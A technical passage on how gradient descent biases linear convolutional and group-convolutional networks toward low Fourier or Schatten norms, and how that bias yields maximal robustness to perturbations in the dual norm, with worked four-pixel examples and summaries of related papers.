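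With the eight symmetries of the square and random inputs, the norm of the group-convolutional network approached the smallest possible for any predictor that fits the data, as estimated with a convex relaxation. The other two networks ended with higher norms. The order was the same for handwritten 1s and 5s from MNIST, with a group of 6,272 elements that combines the shifts of a 28 × 28 grid with the symmetries of the square. The pattern was also the same for ten random inputs and a 200-element group whose coefficients are matrices as large as 8 × 8.

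They also plotted the coefficients for the 60-element symmetry group of a regular 30-sided polygon, which has four 1 × 1 coefficients and fourteen 2 × 2 ones. After training, the group-convolutional network used only some of the 2 × 2 coefficients, and the four entries within each were roughly equal in size, which is consistent with a preference for low rank. The fully connected network showed no such pattern. The ordinary convolutional network was partly sparse, perhaps because the shifts of a row share some of their representations with this group.

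A predictor with few frequencies and low ranks must use many input values. By a theorem of Meshulam, the number of nonzero values multiplied by Σ d_ρ rank β̂(ρ) is at least the number of group elements. In the triangle example, a predictor that uses only one permutation must therefore have full rank at every frequency. The group-convolutional predictors in the plots were dense in the original values, which is consistent with this trade-off.

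The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, but Lawrence and colleagues measured some. They added ReLU units, found the network's best linear approximation near each training example, and averaged the Schatten norms of these approximations. Networks for the 60-element group again tended toward small norms. So did a network trained to tell 0s from 5s in images on a sphere, although it differed from the theory in several other ways, including having 20 and 100 channels in its two trained convolution layers and using the cross-entropy loss because it failed to learn with the exponential one. All these experiments measured training only, so they don't show whether the bias improves accuracy on new data.

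The low-rank preference may also depend on the optimizer. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares nine optimizers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, modeled as a product of two matrices, from too few measurements. Gradient descent and three other optimizers that treat all rotations of the factors alike each reached a relative error below 0.3 at some learning rate, but none of the five that rescale weights individually did. Adam, one of these five, had an error between 0.56 and 0.58 across learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude.

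Singh did not test group convolutions, but their matrix coefficients are products of the same kind. The theory also relies on each filter update matching a gradient step on the filter's Fourier coefficients. Adam breaks this match even for ordinary convolution, because it rescales each filter weight separately.

### Why pooling over the group gives a different bias

The networks in Lawrence and colleagues' theorem end in a dense layer with a separate weight for each group element, so they are not invariant, meaning that their final score can change when the group acts on the input. An invariant linear network would be useless here, because its score could only be a multiple of the sum of the input's values.

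Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, studied steerable networks with an invariant score. Steerable networks are a broad class of equivariant networks that includes group-convolutional ones. In the group-convolutional case, the last layer averages over the group before applying its weights. The input is an ordinary image, and the group acts on it by, for example, mirroring it. Many pixels stay distinguishable under this action, so useful invariant predictors exist.

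Chen and Zhu proved that gradient flow on the exponential loss leads to the invariant linear predictor with the largest ℓ2 margin. They assume that the training loss falls below 1 at some point and that the group's action preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do. The result does not depend on depth or on the group Fourier transform.

Their formula for the predictor explains the difference. Because of the averaging, each hidden filter affects the score only through the sum of its weights over the group, which is its trivial Fourier coefficient, so training cannot favour some frequencies over others. The model is then equivalent to a fully connected linear network applied to x̄, the average of the image and its transformed copies, and training such a network favours a small ℓ2 norm.

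For example, if the group contains only the identity and the mirror reflection, the four-pixel image (3, 1, 1, 1) has the average x̄ = (2, 1, 1, 2), so the invariant network learns β = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2). Its ℓ2 margin is 3.16 on both the image and its mirror image. A fully connected network trained on the original image has a margin of 3.46 on that image but only 2.31 on the mirror image. Chen and Zhu proved that the invariant network's smallest margin over all transformed copies of the training data is never below the fully connected network's.

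They also proved that a fully connected network reaches the same predictor as the invariant one if its training set includes every transformed copy. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives a related result that also covers nonlinear networks. If a network is equivariant and its loss is invariant, each gradient step is the same regardless of the training examples' orientation, so adding transformed copies has no effect on training.

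Chen and Zhu argue that Lawrence and colleagues' theorem cannot explain why equivariant networks generalize well, because it concerns networks that are not invariant. Lawrence and colleagues say that the effect on generalization depends on the task, and that some practical networks, such as the spherical one, also end in a dense layer. The theorems are compatible, and which one is relevant depends on whether a network averages over the group before its last layer.

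### A prediction about robustness

For two layers, the quantity that training minimizes is a norm, so its dual norm gives a prediction about perturbations. The effect of a perturbation δ on the score is

⟨β, δ⟩ = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(β̂(ρ)† δ̂(ρ)),

where |G| is the number of group elements and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Each trace is at most the nuclear norm of β̂(ρ) times the spectral norm of δ̂(ρ). If no δ̂(ρ) has a singular value above ε, the score therefore changes by at most

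(ε/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ ‖β̂(ρ)‖\*.

A two-layer group-convolutional network minimizes this sum, which is a norm. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no other linear predictor withstands a larger ε on every training example. The network should therefore resist perturbations whose group Fourier matrices all have a small spectral norm. The argument does not extend to deeper networks, because the quantity they minimize is not a norm and training may end at a poor stationary point.

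In the triangle example, the group-convolutional predictor withstands perturbations with a spectral norm of up to 4, and the fully connected one up to 3. No linear predictor can exceed 4, because the input itself has a spectral norm of 4 and subtracting it reduces any score to zero. Under the ℓ2 norm, the fully connected predictor is the more robust, withstanding perturbations of up to 2.65 compared with 2.31 for the group-convolutional one.

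A change to a single input value is equally strong at every frequency and in every singular direction, and it must reach 4 to bring the group-convolutional predictor's score to zero. A change concentrated in the one direction that the predictor uses needs an ℓ2 norm of only 2.31. Chen and Zhu's theorem instead predicts that networks that average over the group resist perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm.

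Nobody appears to have published a test of the spectral-norm prediction. A direct test would compare group-convolutional and fully connected networks while limiting the largest singular value of every δ̂(ρ). Faghri and colleagues built an attack with this kind of limit for ordinary convolution, where the singular values are magnitudes of Fourier coefficients. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that limit the nuclear norm of the perturbation's pixel matrix, not of δ̂(ρ).

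The closest experiments on group-convolutional networks instead limit how much an attack can change the pixels. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to nonlinear networks. Without training on adversarial examples, these networks withstood two standard gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than ordinary convolutional networks did. This suggests that equivariant layers can help, but it doesn't show whether a low-rank bias is the reason.

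*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) separated the frequencies of a group. Its quantum model samples an image along concentric rings, and its output stays the same when the image is rotated by certain angles. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman attacked the model with perturbations designed to fool ordinary classifiers. It was vulnerable mainly through the average brightness of each ring, which is the coefficient at frequency zero, and suppressing that frequency made it substantially more robust. Robustness can therefore differ between group frequencies, but these rotations commute, so the experiment provides no evidence about the rank of matrix coefficients.

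Other work on symmetry uses different definitions of robustness. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, tested attacks that exploit excessive invariance, where a network gives the same output for inputs that really differ. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) measures the distance between two inputs after allowing for the group's transformations, so an image and its rotated copy count as identical. Under the spectral norm, rotating a perturbation does not change its size, but an image and its rotated copy can still be far apart.

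## From the margin in one norm to robustness in its dual

Under the conditions of Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, a two-layer convolutional network with full-width kernels approaches the predictor with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among those that give every training example a score of at least 1. Faghri and colleagues turned this result into a statement about adversarial perturbations. Their main tool is a lemma from Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's 2009 textbook on robust optimization, the study of solutions that stay valid when the data are slightly wrong.

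### Maximally robust classifiers

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which finds the worst perturbation of each training example within a chosen budget ε and trains the network on the results. A small budget can produce a less robust classifier than the data allow. If the budget is large enough, a perturbation can turn any training example into any image, so a classifier can do no better than always predict the more common label.

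A maximally robust classifier doesn't depend on a choice of ε, because ε is maximized. Within a given family of classifiers, it is the one that labels every training example correctly under all perturbations of norm up to ε, for the largest possible ε, so it maximizes the smallest robust radius in the training set. It exists only if some member of the family labels the whole training set correctly, which for linear classifiers means that the data must be linearly separable.

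### The lemma and its proof

Let ‖·‖ be the norm that limits the perturbation and ‖·‖\* its dual. The score is ⟨β, x⟩ + b, where b is an optional constant. For linearly separable data, these three problems have the same solutions, up to a rescaling of β and b:

- maximal robustness: maximize the smallest robust radius under ‖·‖
- maximum margin: maximize the smallest value of yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) / ‖β‖\*
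- minimum norm: minimize ‖β‖\* subject to yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 for every n

The proof has five steps.

1. A perturbation δ changes yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) by yₙ⟨β, δ⟩. This change is the same for every image with the same label, and it does not involve b.
2. By the definition of the dual norm, the worst δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes this change equal to −ε‖β‖\*.
3. The label therefore survives every such perturbation exactly when yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) > ε‖β‖\*. Dividing by ‖β‖\* shows that the robust radius of example n is yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) / ‖β‖\*. (At exactly this radius the worst perturbation brings the score to zero.)
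4. The smallest of these radii over the training set is the margin, so maximizing one maximizes the other.
5. Multiplying β and b by a positive number changes no prediction, so we can set the lowest value of yₙ(⟨β, xₙ⟩ + b) to 1. The margin is then 1/‖β‖\*, which is largest when ‖β‖\* is smallest.

The theorems about training leave out the constant b, so Faghri and colleagues suggest either appending a pixel that always equals 1 or subtracting the mean from the data. These can give different classifiers. For example, the training data might be two one-pixel images, one with brightness 10 and label +1, the other with brightness −1 and label −1. The most robust threshold is halfway between them, at 4.5, with a radius of 5.5. Subtracting the mean gives this threshold. With an appended pixel, the ℓ2 norm also penalizes b, and the largest ℓ2 margin puts the threshold at 1, with a radius of only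 2. This classifier is maximally robust to perturbations that can also change the appended pixel, but no attacker can change that pixel.

The lemma turns any theorem about the norm that training minimizes into a theorem about robustness. For example, gradient descent on β itself leads to maximal robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. Faghri and colleagues derive similar guarantees for sign gradient descent under ℓ1 perturbations and for coordinate descent under ℓ∞ perturbations. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the analysis of such optimizers to adversarial training.

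### The guarantee for convolutional networks

Training the two-layer convolutional network minimizes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm ‖β̂‖₁, so we measure the perturbation δ in the dual norm, the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm ‖δ̂‖∞. This is the largest magnitude of any Fourier coefficient of δ, so bounding it limits the strength of each wave in the perturbation separately.

Because the unitary transform preserves inner products, the duality follows from Hölder's inequality:

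|⟨β, δ⟩| = |⟨β̂, δ̂⟩| ≤ ‖β̂‖₁ ‖δ̂‖∞.

For an example with label y, the worst perturbation of size ε reaches this bound. At every frequency that the predictor uses, it has the coefficient

δ̂[k] = −yε β̂[k] / |β̂[k]|.

Each wave in the perturbation has the full permitted strength and the phase that lowers yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ the most.

The worst perturbation δ is real, so an attacker can add it to an image. If it were complex, as a vector with arbitrary Fourier coefficients can be, the true robust radius would be larger than the formula gives. Because β is real, β̂[D − k] is the complex conjugate of β̂[k]. Dividing by the magnitude preserves this symmetry, so δ̂ has it too, which makes δ real. Faghri and colleagues use the same argument to show that the best step for an attack in the Fourier basis is a real image.

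Faghri and colleagues' Corollary 2 follows from the duality, the lemma, and Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem. For almost all linearly separable datasets, under the theorem's conditions on step size and convergence, gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network with full-width kernels converges in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust to perturbations bounded in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. The robust radius depends only on the direction of β, so it approaches its largest possible value during training. If several predictors have the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, they all have this radius.

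We can check the corollary on the two four-pixel training sets used earlier. One contains only (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, and the other also contains (1, 3, 1, 1) with label −1. As before, b is zero.

| Training set | Network | ‖β̂‖₁ at a lowest score of 1 | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | Fully connected | 0.50 | 2 |
| One example | Convolutional, two layers | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two examples | Fully connected | 1.21 | 0.83 |
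| Two examples | Convolutional, two layers | 1 | 1 |

In the first set, a perturbation that brings the convolutional score to zero must reach a strength of 3 at the constant frequency, which lowers every pixel by 1.5. In the second set, no classifier can have a radius above 1. The perturbation (1, −1, 0, 0) has a Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of 1. Subtracting it from the first image gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and so does adding it to the second, but a classifier can't assign both labels to the same image.

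### Why the guarantee stops at two layers

Deeper convolutional networks tend to have a small ‖β̂‖_(2/L), but for L > 2 no kind of perturbation corresponds to this quantity. For any set of allowed perturbations, the worst-case drop in the score is a maximum of linear functions of β, so it is convex, while ‖β̂‖_(2/L) is not. The second step of the proof therefore has no counterpart for deeper networks.

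Linear convolutional networks with more than two layers can lose robustness even when training finds the global minimum of their penalty. Suppose the images (3, −1, 3, −1) and (3, 1, 3, 1) both have label +1. Their Fourier coefficients are (2, 0, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 2, 0). Among predictors with margin at least 1 on both images, β̂ = (1/6, 0, 1/6, 0) has the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, and its robust radius in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is 3. For L = 4 layers, the penalty is Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(1/2), which is 0.82 for this predictor. Its minimum is 0.71, reached by two predictors, one of which is (1/2, 0, 0, 0). That predictor uses one frequency instead of two, but its radius is only 2.

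Training may also end at a worse stationary point. Of the seven stationary points listed earlier for a four-layer network and the single image (3, 1, 1, 1), only the best has the maximal Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 3. The other six have radii between 1 and 1.2, which are smaller than the fully connected network's radius of 2.

### What "maximally robust" promises

The guarantee applies only to the training examples. For a linear predictor, the distance from a new image to the decision boundary is |⟨β, x⟩| / ‖β̂‖₁ in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, but the theorem gives no lower bound on this distance and doesn't ensure that the predicted label is correct. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study accuracy on new data.

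The network is maximally robust only in comparison with other linear classifiers on the same data. A nonlinear classifier can have a larger radius. For example, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training example has a radius of at least half the smallest distance between two examples with opposite labels. A linear classifier must also separate all weighted averages of the examples in one class from those of the other, and these averages can lie much closer together than the examples themselves.

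The maximal radius can also be tiny. Two nearly identical training images with opposite labels limit every classifier to a small radius, and the guarantee covers only the smallest radius in the training set. Maximal robustness in one norm also does not imply maximal robustness in another. In his thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) adds that such guarantees may not suffice for a particular task or application.

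### The test on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the corollary on random data with dimension D = 100. They drew every input value from a standard normal distribution and labelled the inputs with a random linear classifier, so the data were always linearly separable. The ratio of dimensions to examples took the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 examples down to about three. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

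For reference, they solved the minimum-norm problem directly with CVXPY, a standard optimization library, since the problem is convex and small. They then trained a two-layer linear convolutional network by gradient descent for 10,000 steps, tuning the learning rate between 0.00001 and 50. To measure the radius, they generated adversarial examples at a range of budgets and recorded the largest budget at which the classifier made no errors. Researchers test nonlinear networks the same way, because no formula is available for them. Margins computed from the formula gave matching plots.

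A linear model trained with an explicit penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ reached about the same radius as the solver. This agrees with another of their corollaries, which applies the lemma to a theorem by Rosset and colleagues. By that theorem, a classifier trained with a norm penalty approaches the largest margin in that norm as the penalty's strength goes to zero. The convolutional network, which had no such penalty, approached the optimum slowly and remained slightly below it.

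Faghri later investigated this gap. Higher numerical precision did not reduce it, and checks of the Fourier scaling and the convolution code found no errors. The size of the gap depended on the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Tuning the initial scale closed the gap for inputs with two dimensions, but a suitable scale was harder to find for 100 dimensions. Faghri attributes the gap mainly to limited training time, but allows that Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem might omit a necessary condition.

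Limited training time is the more likely cause, because networks with large initial weights stay near the ℓ2 solution for a long time. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the predicted effect more firmly than the exact limit. It also provides little evidence about photographs, because its independent normal inputs have the same average power at every frequency.

### Where the proof fails for nonlinear networks

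The proof depends on its first step, where a perturbation has the same effect on every image with the same label. For a nonlinear classifier φ, the score φ(x + δ) does not split into a term in x and a term in δ, so the worst perturbation can differ from image to image, and no single norm of a weight vector measures its effect.

Faghri and colleagues recover part of the lemma for classifiers that are exactly linear near the training data. Suppose that, within a distance ξ of every training example, the score is

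φ(xₙ + δ) = φ(xₙ) + ⟨∇φ(xₙ), δ⟩,

where ∇φ(xₙ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The same proof then gives a robust radius of

yₙφ(xₙ) / ‖∇φ(xₙ)‖\*,

as long as this is smaller than ξ. The gradient takes the place of β but can differ between examples. If its dual norm is the same at all of them, the problem again becomes one of maximizing a margin.

The formula can be badly wrong if the score is nonlinear within the radius. For example, a one-pixel classifier's score might be 1 for |x| ≤ 0.1 and then fall by 100 for each further unit of |x|. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the formula gives an infinite radius, but the score reaches zero at |x| = 0.11. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a network look robust to attacks that follow the gradient.

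A second obstacle is that training a nonlinear network favours weights with a small norm, which may not give a small gradient at the training images. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that in fully connected ReLU networks, the smallest score divided by a suitable power of the weight norm is a lower bound on the ℓ2 radius. The radius can be larger than this bound, so the network with the largest bound may not be the most robust.

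Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two goals can conflict. They considered two-layer ReLU networks trained on a limited number of nearly orthogonal D-pixel images of norm √D. Some such network fits the data and is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size proportional to √D. But at every stationary point of the weight-norm problem, a single much smaller perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changes the network's classification of every training image. This holds for any width and any starting point from which gradient flow brings the loss to zero.

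Of two networks that fit the same labels, the one with smaller weights can be much less robust. In one example, the data are 1,000 exactly orthogonal images with 3,000 pixels and norm 55, half with each label. The robust construction gives each image its own ReLU unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit's output at zero for all other images. It withstands any perturbation of norm less than 27, but its squared weights add up to about 2,000. Two units without thresholds, one responding to the sum of the positive images and one to the sum of the negative ones, also fit every label. Their squared weights add up to 1.6, but a perturbation of norm 1.7 is enough to bring the score of any image to zero.

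The conflict depends on the data and the activation function. Frei and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found it in ReLU networks trained on clustered data, even though they classified new examples well. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that gradient flow reaches a robust network on such data if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the standard ReLU.

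Even when training converges to the most robust nonlinear network, it can do so extremely slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed two ReLU units trained on two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. Once the network classifies both images correctly, its decision threshold moves towards zero, the most robust position. The threshold's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights and whose denominator grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. For almost every initialisation, the gap between the network's robustness radius and the best possible one therefore shrinks like 1/log t, the same rate as for linear classifiers. If the constant is 1, the threshold is still about 0.07 from zero after a million units of training time (steps multiplied by step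 size).

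## Which perturbations a frequency-sparse linear predictor resists

In the limit of training, a two-layer convolutional network with full-width kernels has the largest possible robust radius in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. Most attacks limit a perturbation's pixel values, not its Fourier coefficients. To apply the guarantee to these attacks, we need to know how large a single Fourier coefficient can become within a given pixel limit.

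### From pixel budgets to wave strengths

Three inequalities relate the strongest Fourier coefficient of a perturbation δ to its size in pixels.

- ‖δ̂‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁/√D. Each coefficient is 1/√D times a sum of pixel changes, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude one. The magnitude of the sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes.
- ‖δ̂‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. The squared magnitudes of all the coefficients add up to ‖δ‖₂², so no coefficient can exceed ‖δ‖₂.
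- ‖δ̂‖∞ ≤ √D ‖δ‖∞. With D pixels, ‖δ‖₁ is at most D‖δ‖∞, and the first inequality does the rest.

A predictor that withstands every perturbation with a Fourier-ℓ∞ norm below r also withstands every perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below √D r, an ℓ2 norm below r, or an ℓ∞ norm below r/√D. For a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, D is 1024, so the guaranteed radii are 32r, r and r/32. The table shows the strength of the strongest wave in some typical perturbations of such an image, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

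| Perturbation | ‖δ‖₁ | ‖δ‖₂ | ‖δ‖∞ | Largest Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Each pixel changes by 8/255, with random signs | 32 | 1.0 | 0.031 | about 0.08 |
| A wave of amplitude 8/255 | about 20 | 0.71 | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| Every pixel brightens by 8/255 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 1.0 |

Turning one pixel from black to white is an obvious change, but it contains each frequency at a strength of only 0.031. A faint wave is 16 times as strong at its own frequency, and an attacker would have to turn at least 17 pixels from black to white to match it.

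The first inequality implies that perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm, which change only a few pixels, are weak at every frequency. A one-pixel change contains all frequencies but spreads its energy evenly over them. Faghri and colleagues instead state that perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm have at least one frequency stronger than the trained network's robust radius.

We can also calculate the Fourier-ℓ∞ radii that would guarantee safety against the AutoAttack budgets listed earlier, although those budgets are meant for colour images. On a 1024-pixel grey image, the radius must exceed 0.375 for the ℓ1 budget of 12, 0.5 for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 1.0 for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

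### Few frequencies require many pixels

These guarantees are lower bounds, and the actual radii can be much larger. The actual radii depend on how β distributes its weight over the pixels. The uncertainty principle restricts this distribution. If β has P nonzero pixel weights and Q nonzero Fourier coefficients, then P × Q ≥ D. According to *The uncertainty principle* (2020), Donoho and Stark introduced this kind of result in 1989 for signal processing. Meshulam's theorem on groups extends it and limits the predictors of group-convolutional networks.

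*Uncertainty in time–frequency representations on finite Abelian groups and applications* gives a short proof. In the notation used here, it has three steps:

1. The first inequality above holds for any vector, so ‖β̂‖∞ ≤ ‖β‖₁/√D.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖β‖₁ ≤ √P ‖β‖₂.
3. The transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, and only Q coefficients are nonzero, so ‖β‖₂ = ‖β̂‖₂ ≤ √Q ‖β̂‖∞.

If a nonzero linear predictor β on D pixels has P nonzero weights and Q nonzero Fourier coefficients, then ‖β̂‖∞ ≤ √(PQ/D) ‖β̂‖∞, so PQ is at least D. On a 1024-pixel image, a predictor with four nonzero Fourier coefficients must use at least 256 pixels. The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) reaches the bound exactly. Its unitary Fourier transform is also (1, 0, 1, 0), so it uses two pixels and two frequencies.

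Finite training rarely produces exact zeros, so a version that uses norms is more useful. The effective number of frequencies is Q_eff = (‖β̂‖₁/‖β̂‖₂)². It equals Q when all nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude and is smaller when a few dominate. The inverse transform has the same form as the transform, so no pixel weight exceeds ‖β̂‖₁/√D, which equals √(Q_eff/D) ‖β‖₂. Because ‖β‖₂² is at most ‖β‖₁ ‖β‖∞, limiting the largest weight makes ‖β‖₁ large relative to ‖β‖₂.

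A robust radius is the score divided by the dual norm of β, so these facts about β give two statements about attacks:

- The ℓ1 radius is at least √(D/Q_eff) times the ℓ2 radius.
- The ℓ∞ radius is at most √(Q_eff/D) times the ℓ2 radius.

With D = 1024 and Q_eff = 4, the ℓ1 radius is at least 16 times the ℓ2 radius, and the ℓ∞ radius is at most 1/16 of the ℓ2 radius. For a predictor that uses a single pixel, all three radii are equal. Spreading β over many pixels leaves an ℓ1 attacker with no heavily weighted pixel to target, but it helps an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change all the pixels at once so that each change pushes the score in the same direction.

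A predictor can spread its weight over many pixels without being frequency-sparse. If its 1024 weights look like independent normal random numbers, its ℓ∞ radius is about 1/26 of its ℓ2 radius, and its ℓ1 radius is about 9 times its ℓ2 radius. For a predictor made of a single wave, these ratios are about 1/29 and 23. For a given ℓ2 radius, frequency sparsity therefore makes a predictor considerably more resistant to ℓ1 attacks and only slightly less resistant to ℓ∞ attacks.

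### The robustness profile of the four-pixel example

We can compute every radius exactly for the training image x = (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1. For example, the predictor for two-weight kernels, β = (0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15), gives x a score of 1. Its largest weight is 0.2, so its ℓ1 radius is 1/0.2 = 5. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.308, so its ℓ2 radius is 3.24, and its ℓ1 norm is 0.6, so its ℓ∞ radius is 1.67. Its Fourier coefficients (0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.05) add up to 0.4, so its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is 2.5.

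The table lists the robustness profiles of the two-layer convolutional networks at each kernel size, with the diagonal network on pixels for comparison. The fully connected network has the same profile as the convolutional network with K = 1. Bold marks the largest radius that any linear predictor can reach on this image.

| Network | Energy of β outside the constant frequency | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
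|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, K = 1 | 25% | 4.0 | **3.46** | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional, K = 2 | 5% | 5.0 | 3.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional, K = 3 | 0.4% | 5.6 | 3.10 | 1.56 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional, K = 4 | 0% | **6.0** | 3.00 | 1.50 | **3.0** |
| Diagonal on pixels | 75% | 3.0 | 3.00 | **3.00** | 1.5 |

As the kernel widens, the predictor becomes more robust in the ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞ norms and less robust in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is also a lower bound on the ℓ2 radius. This bound rises from 2 to 3 at full width while the actual ℓ2 radius falls from 3.46 to 3, so a higher bound does not imply greater ℓ2 robustness.

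A linear predictor with more high-frequency content can be more robust, so removing high frequencies from a linear classifier does not in itself make it robust. The one-weight network has a quarter of its energy outside the constant frequency, including some in strict alternation, the finest pattern. Its ℓ2 radius is 15% larger and its ℓ∞ radius 33% larger than those of the full-width network, which has all its energy at the constant frequency. The diagonal network has three quarters of its energy outside the constant frequency and the largest ℓ∞ radius of all. The finer patterns in x contribute to these predictors' scores, so an attacker has to cancel that contribution as well.

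The pixel norms do not favour high frequencies over low ones either. Reversing the sign of every second pixel in the training image and of every second weight in β leaves all scores and norms unchanged, but it turns the constant pattern into a strictly alternating one and generally turns coarse waves into fine ones. The image (3, −1, 1, −1) therefore gives exactly the same convolutional radii as (3, 1, 1, 1), although its full-width predictor uses only the finest pattern. For linear predictors, any link between robustness and high or low frequency must come from the data.

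The predictors rank in the same order for random noise as in the ℓ2 column, because independent normal noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖β‖₂. With σ = 2, the one-weight predictor misclassifies the training image 4.2% of the time and the full-width predictor 6.7%.

A robust radius describes the worst perturbation of a given size, but a frequency-sparse predictor can be much safer against other perturbations. In this example, adding any multiple of the alternating pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) leaves the full-width predictor's score unchanged, whereas adding six times the pattern brings the one-weight predictor's score to zero.

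### Which trends hold for other training sets

On any training set, one-weight kernels give the largest ℓ2 radius of all linear predictors, and full-width kernels give the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. Neither network necessarily maximizes the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius, and which network has the larger radius in those norms depends on the data. Each table entry gives the radius for K = 1 and then for K = 4.

| Training images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Fourier-ℓ∞ |
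|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1), label +1 | 4 → 6 | 3.46 → 3 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 3 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1), label +1, and (1, 3, 1, 1), label −1 | 2 → 2 | 1.41 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.83 → 1 |
| (2, 2, 0, −1), label +1 | 4.5 → 4.33 | 3 → 2.55 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 1.61 → 1.80 |
| (3, 1, −3, 1), label +1 | 6.67 → 6 | 4.47 → 4.24 | 2.5 → 3 | 2.5 → 3 |

For the image (3, 1, −3, 1), wide kernels reduce the ℓ1 radius and increase the ℓ∞ radius, the reverse of the original example. The dominant wave in this image is (1, 0, −1, 0), which is nonzero at only two of the four pixels, so the frequency-sparse predictor has fewer nonzero weights than the image has nonzero pixels. Real images have far more pixels, and a predictor with few frequencies must use many of them.

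The ℓ2 loss from wide kernels has a limit, which follows from two of Jagadeesan and colleagues' bounds on the induced regularizer. Let β₁ be the predictor with the largest ℓ2 margin and β_K the one that minimizes R for kernels of size K, both scaled to a lowest score of 1. Then

2√(D/K) ‖β_K‖₂ ≤ R(β_K) ≤ R(β₁) ≤ 2√D ‖β₁‖₂,

so ‖β_K‖₂ is at most √K ‖β₁‖₂. The ℓ2 radius is therefore at least 1/√K of the maximum. The same argument with the Fourier-ℓ1 bounds shows that the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is at least 1/√⌈D/K⌉ of its maximum. A three-weight kernel on a row of pixels keeps at least 58% of the best ℓ2 radius, and a 3 × 3 filter, with K = 9, at least a third. For full-width kernels the limit is 1/√D, which on a 1024-pixel image is only 3%.

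An image with a single bright dot on a dark background comes close to this worst case. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) used such images to study classifiers that must give every circular shift of an image the same label. They proved that a linear classifier of this kind can separate the classes only by their zero-frequency component. The average score ⟨β, x⟩ over all shifts of x is β̂[0] x̂[0], so the other frequencies only make the score vary from shift to shift, which can reduce the margin but never increase it.

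Suppose two images are zero everywhere except at the same single pixel, which is +1 in one image and −1 in the other. The best linear classifier for separating them has an ℓ2 radius of 1. Requiring shift invariance reduces the radius to 1/√D, because a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the average brightness, which one pixel barely affects. Singla and colleagues found similar values in trained nonlinear networks, where the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√D for the shift-invariant convolutional network.

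A linear convolutional network that ends in a dense layer need not be shift-invariant, but training it with full-width kernels can lead to the same constant predictor. An image of a single bright dot contains every frequency equally, so many predictors that fit it share the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, including the one-pixel predictor and the constant one. A slight brightening of the whole image can break this tie. If a 1024-pixel image has a dot of brightness 1 and label +1, adding 0.0001 to every pixel makes the constant frequency about 10% stronger than any other, and the constant predictor becomes the only optimum.

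| Network | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.031 |
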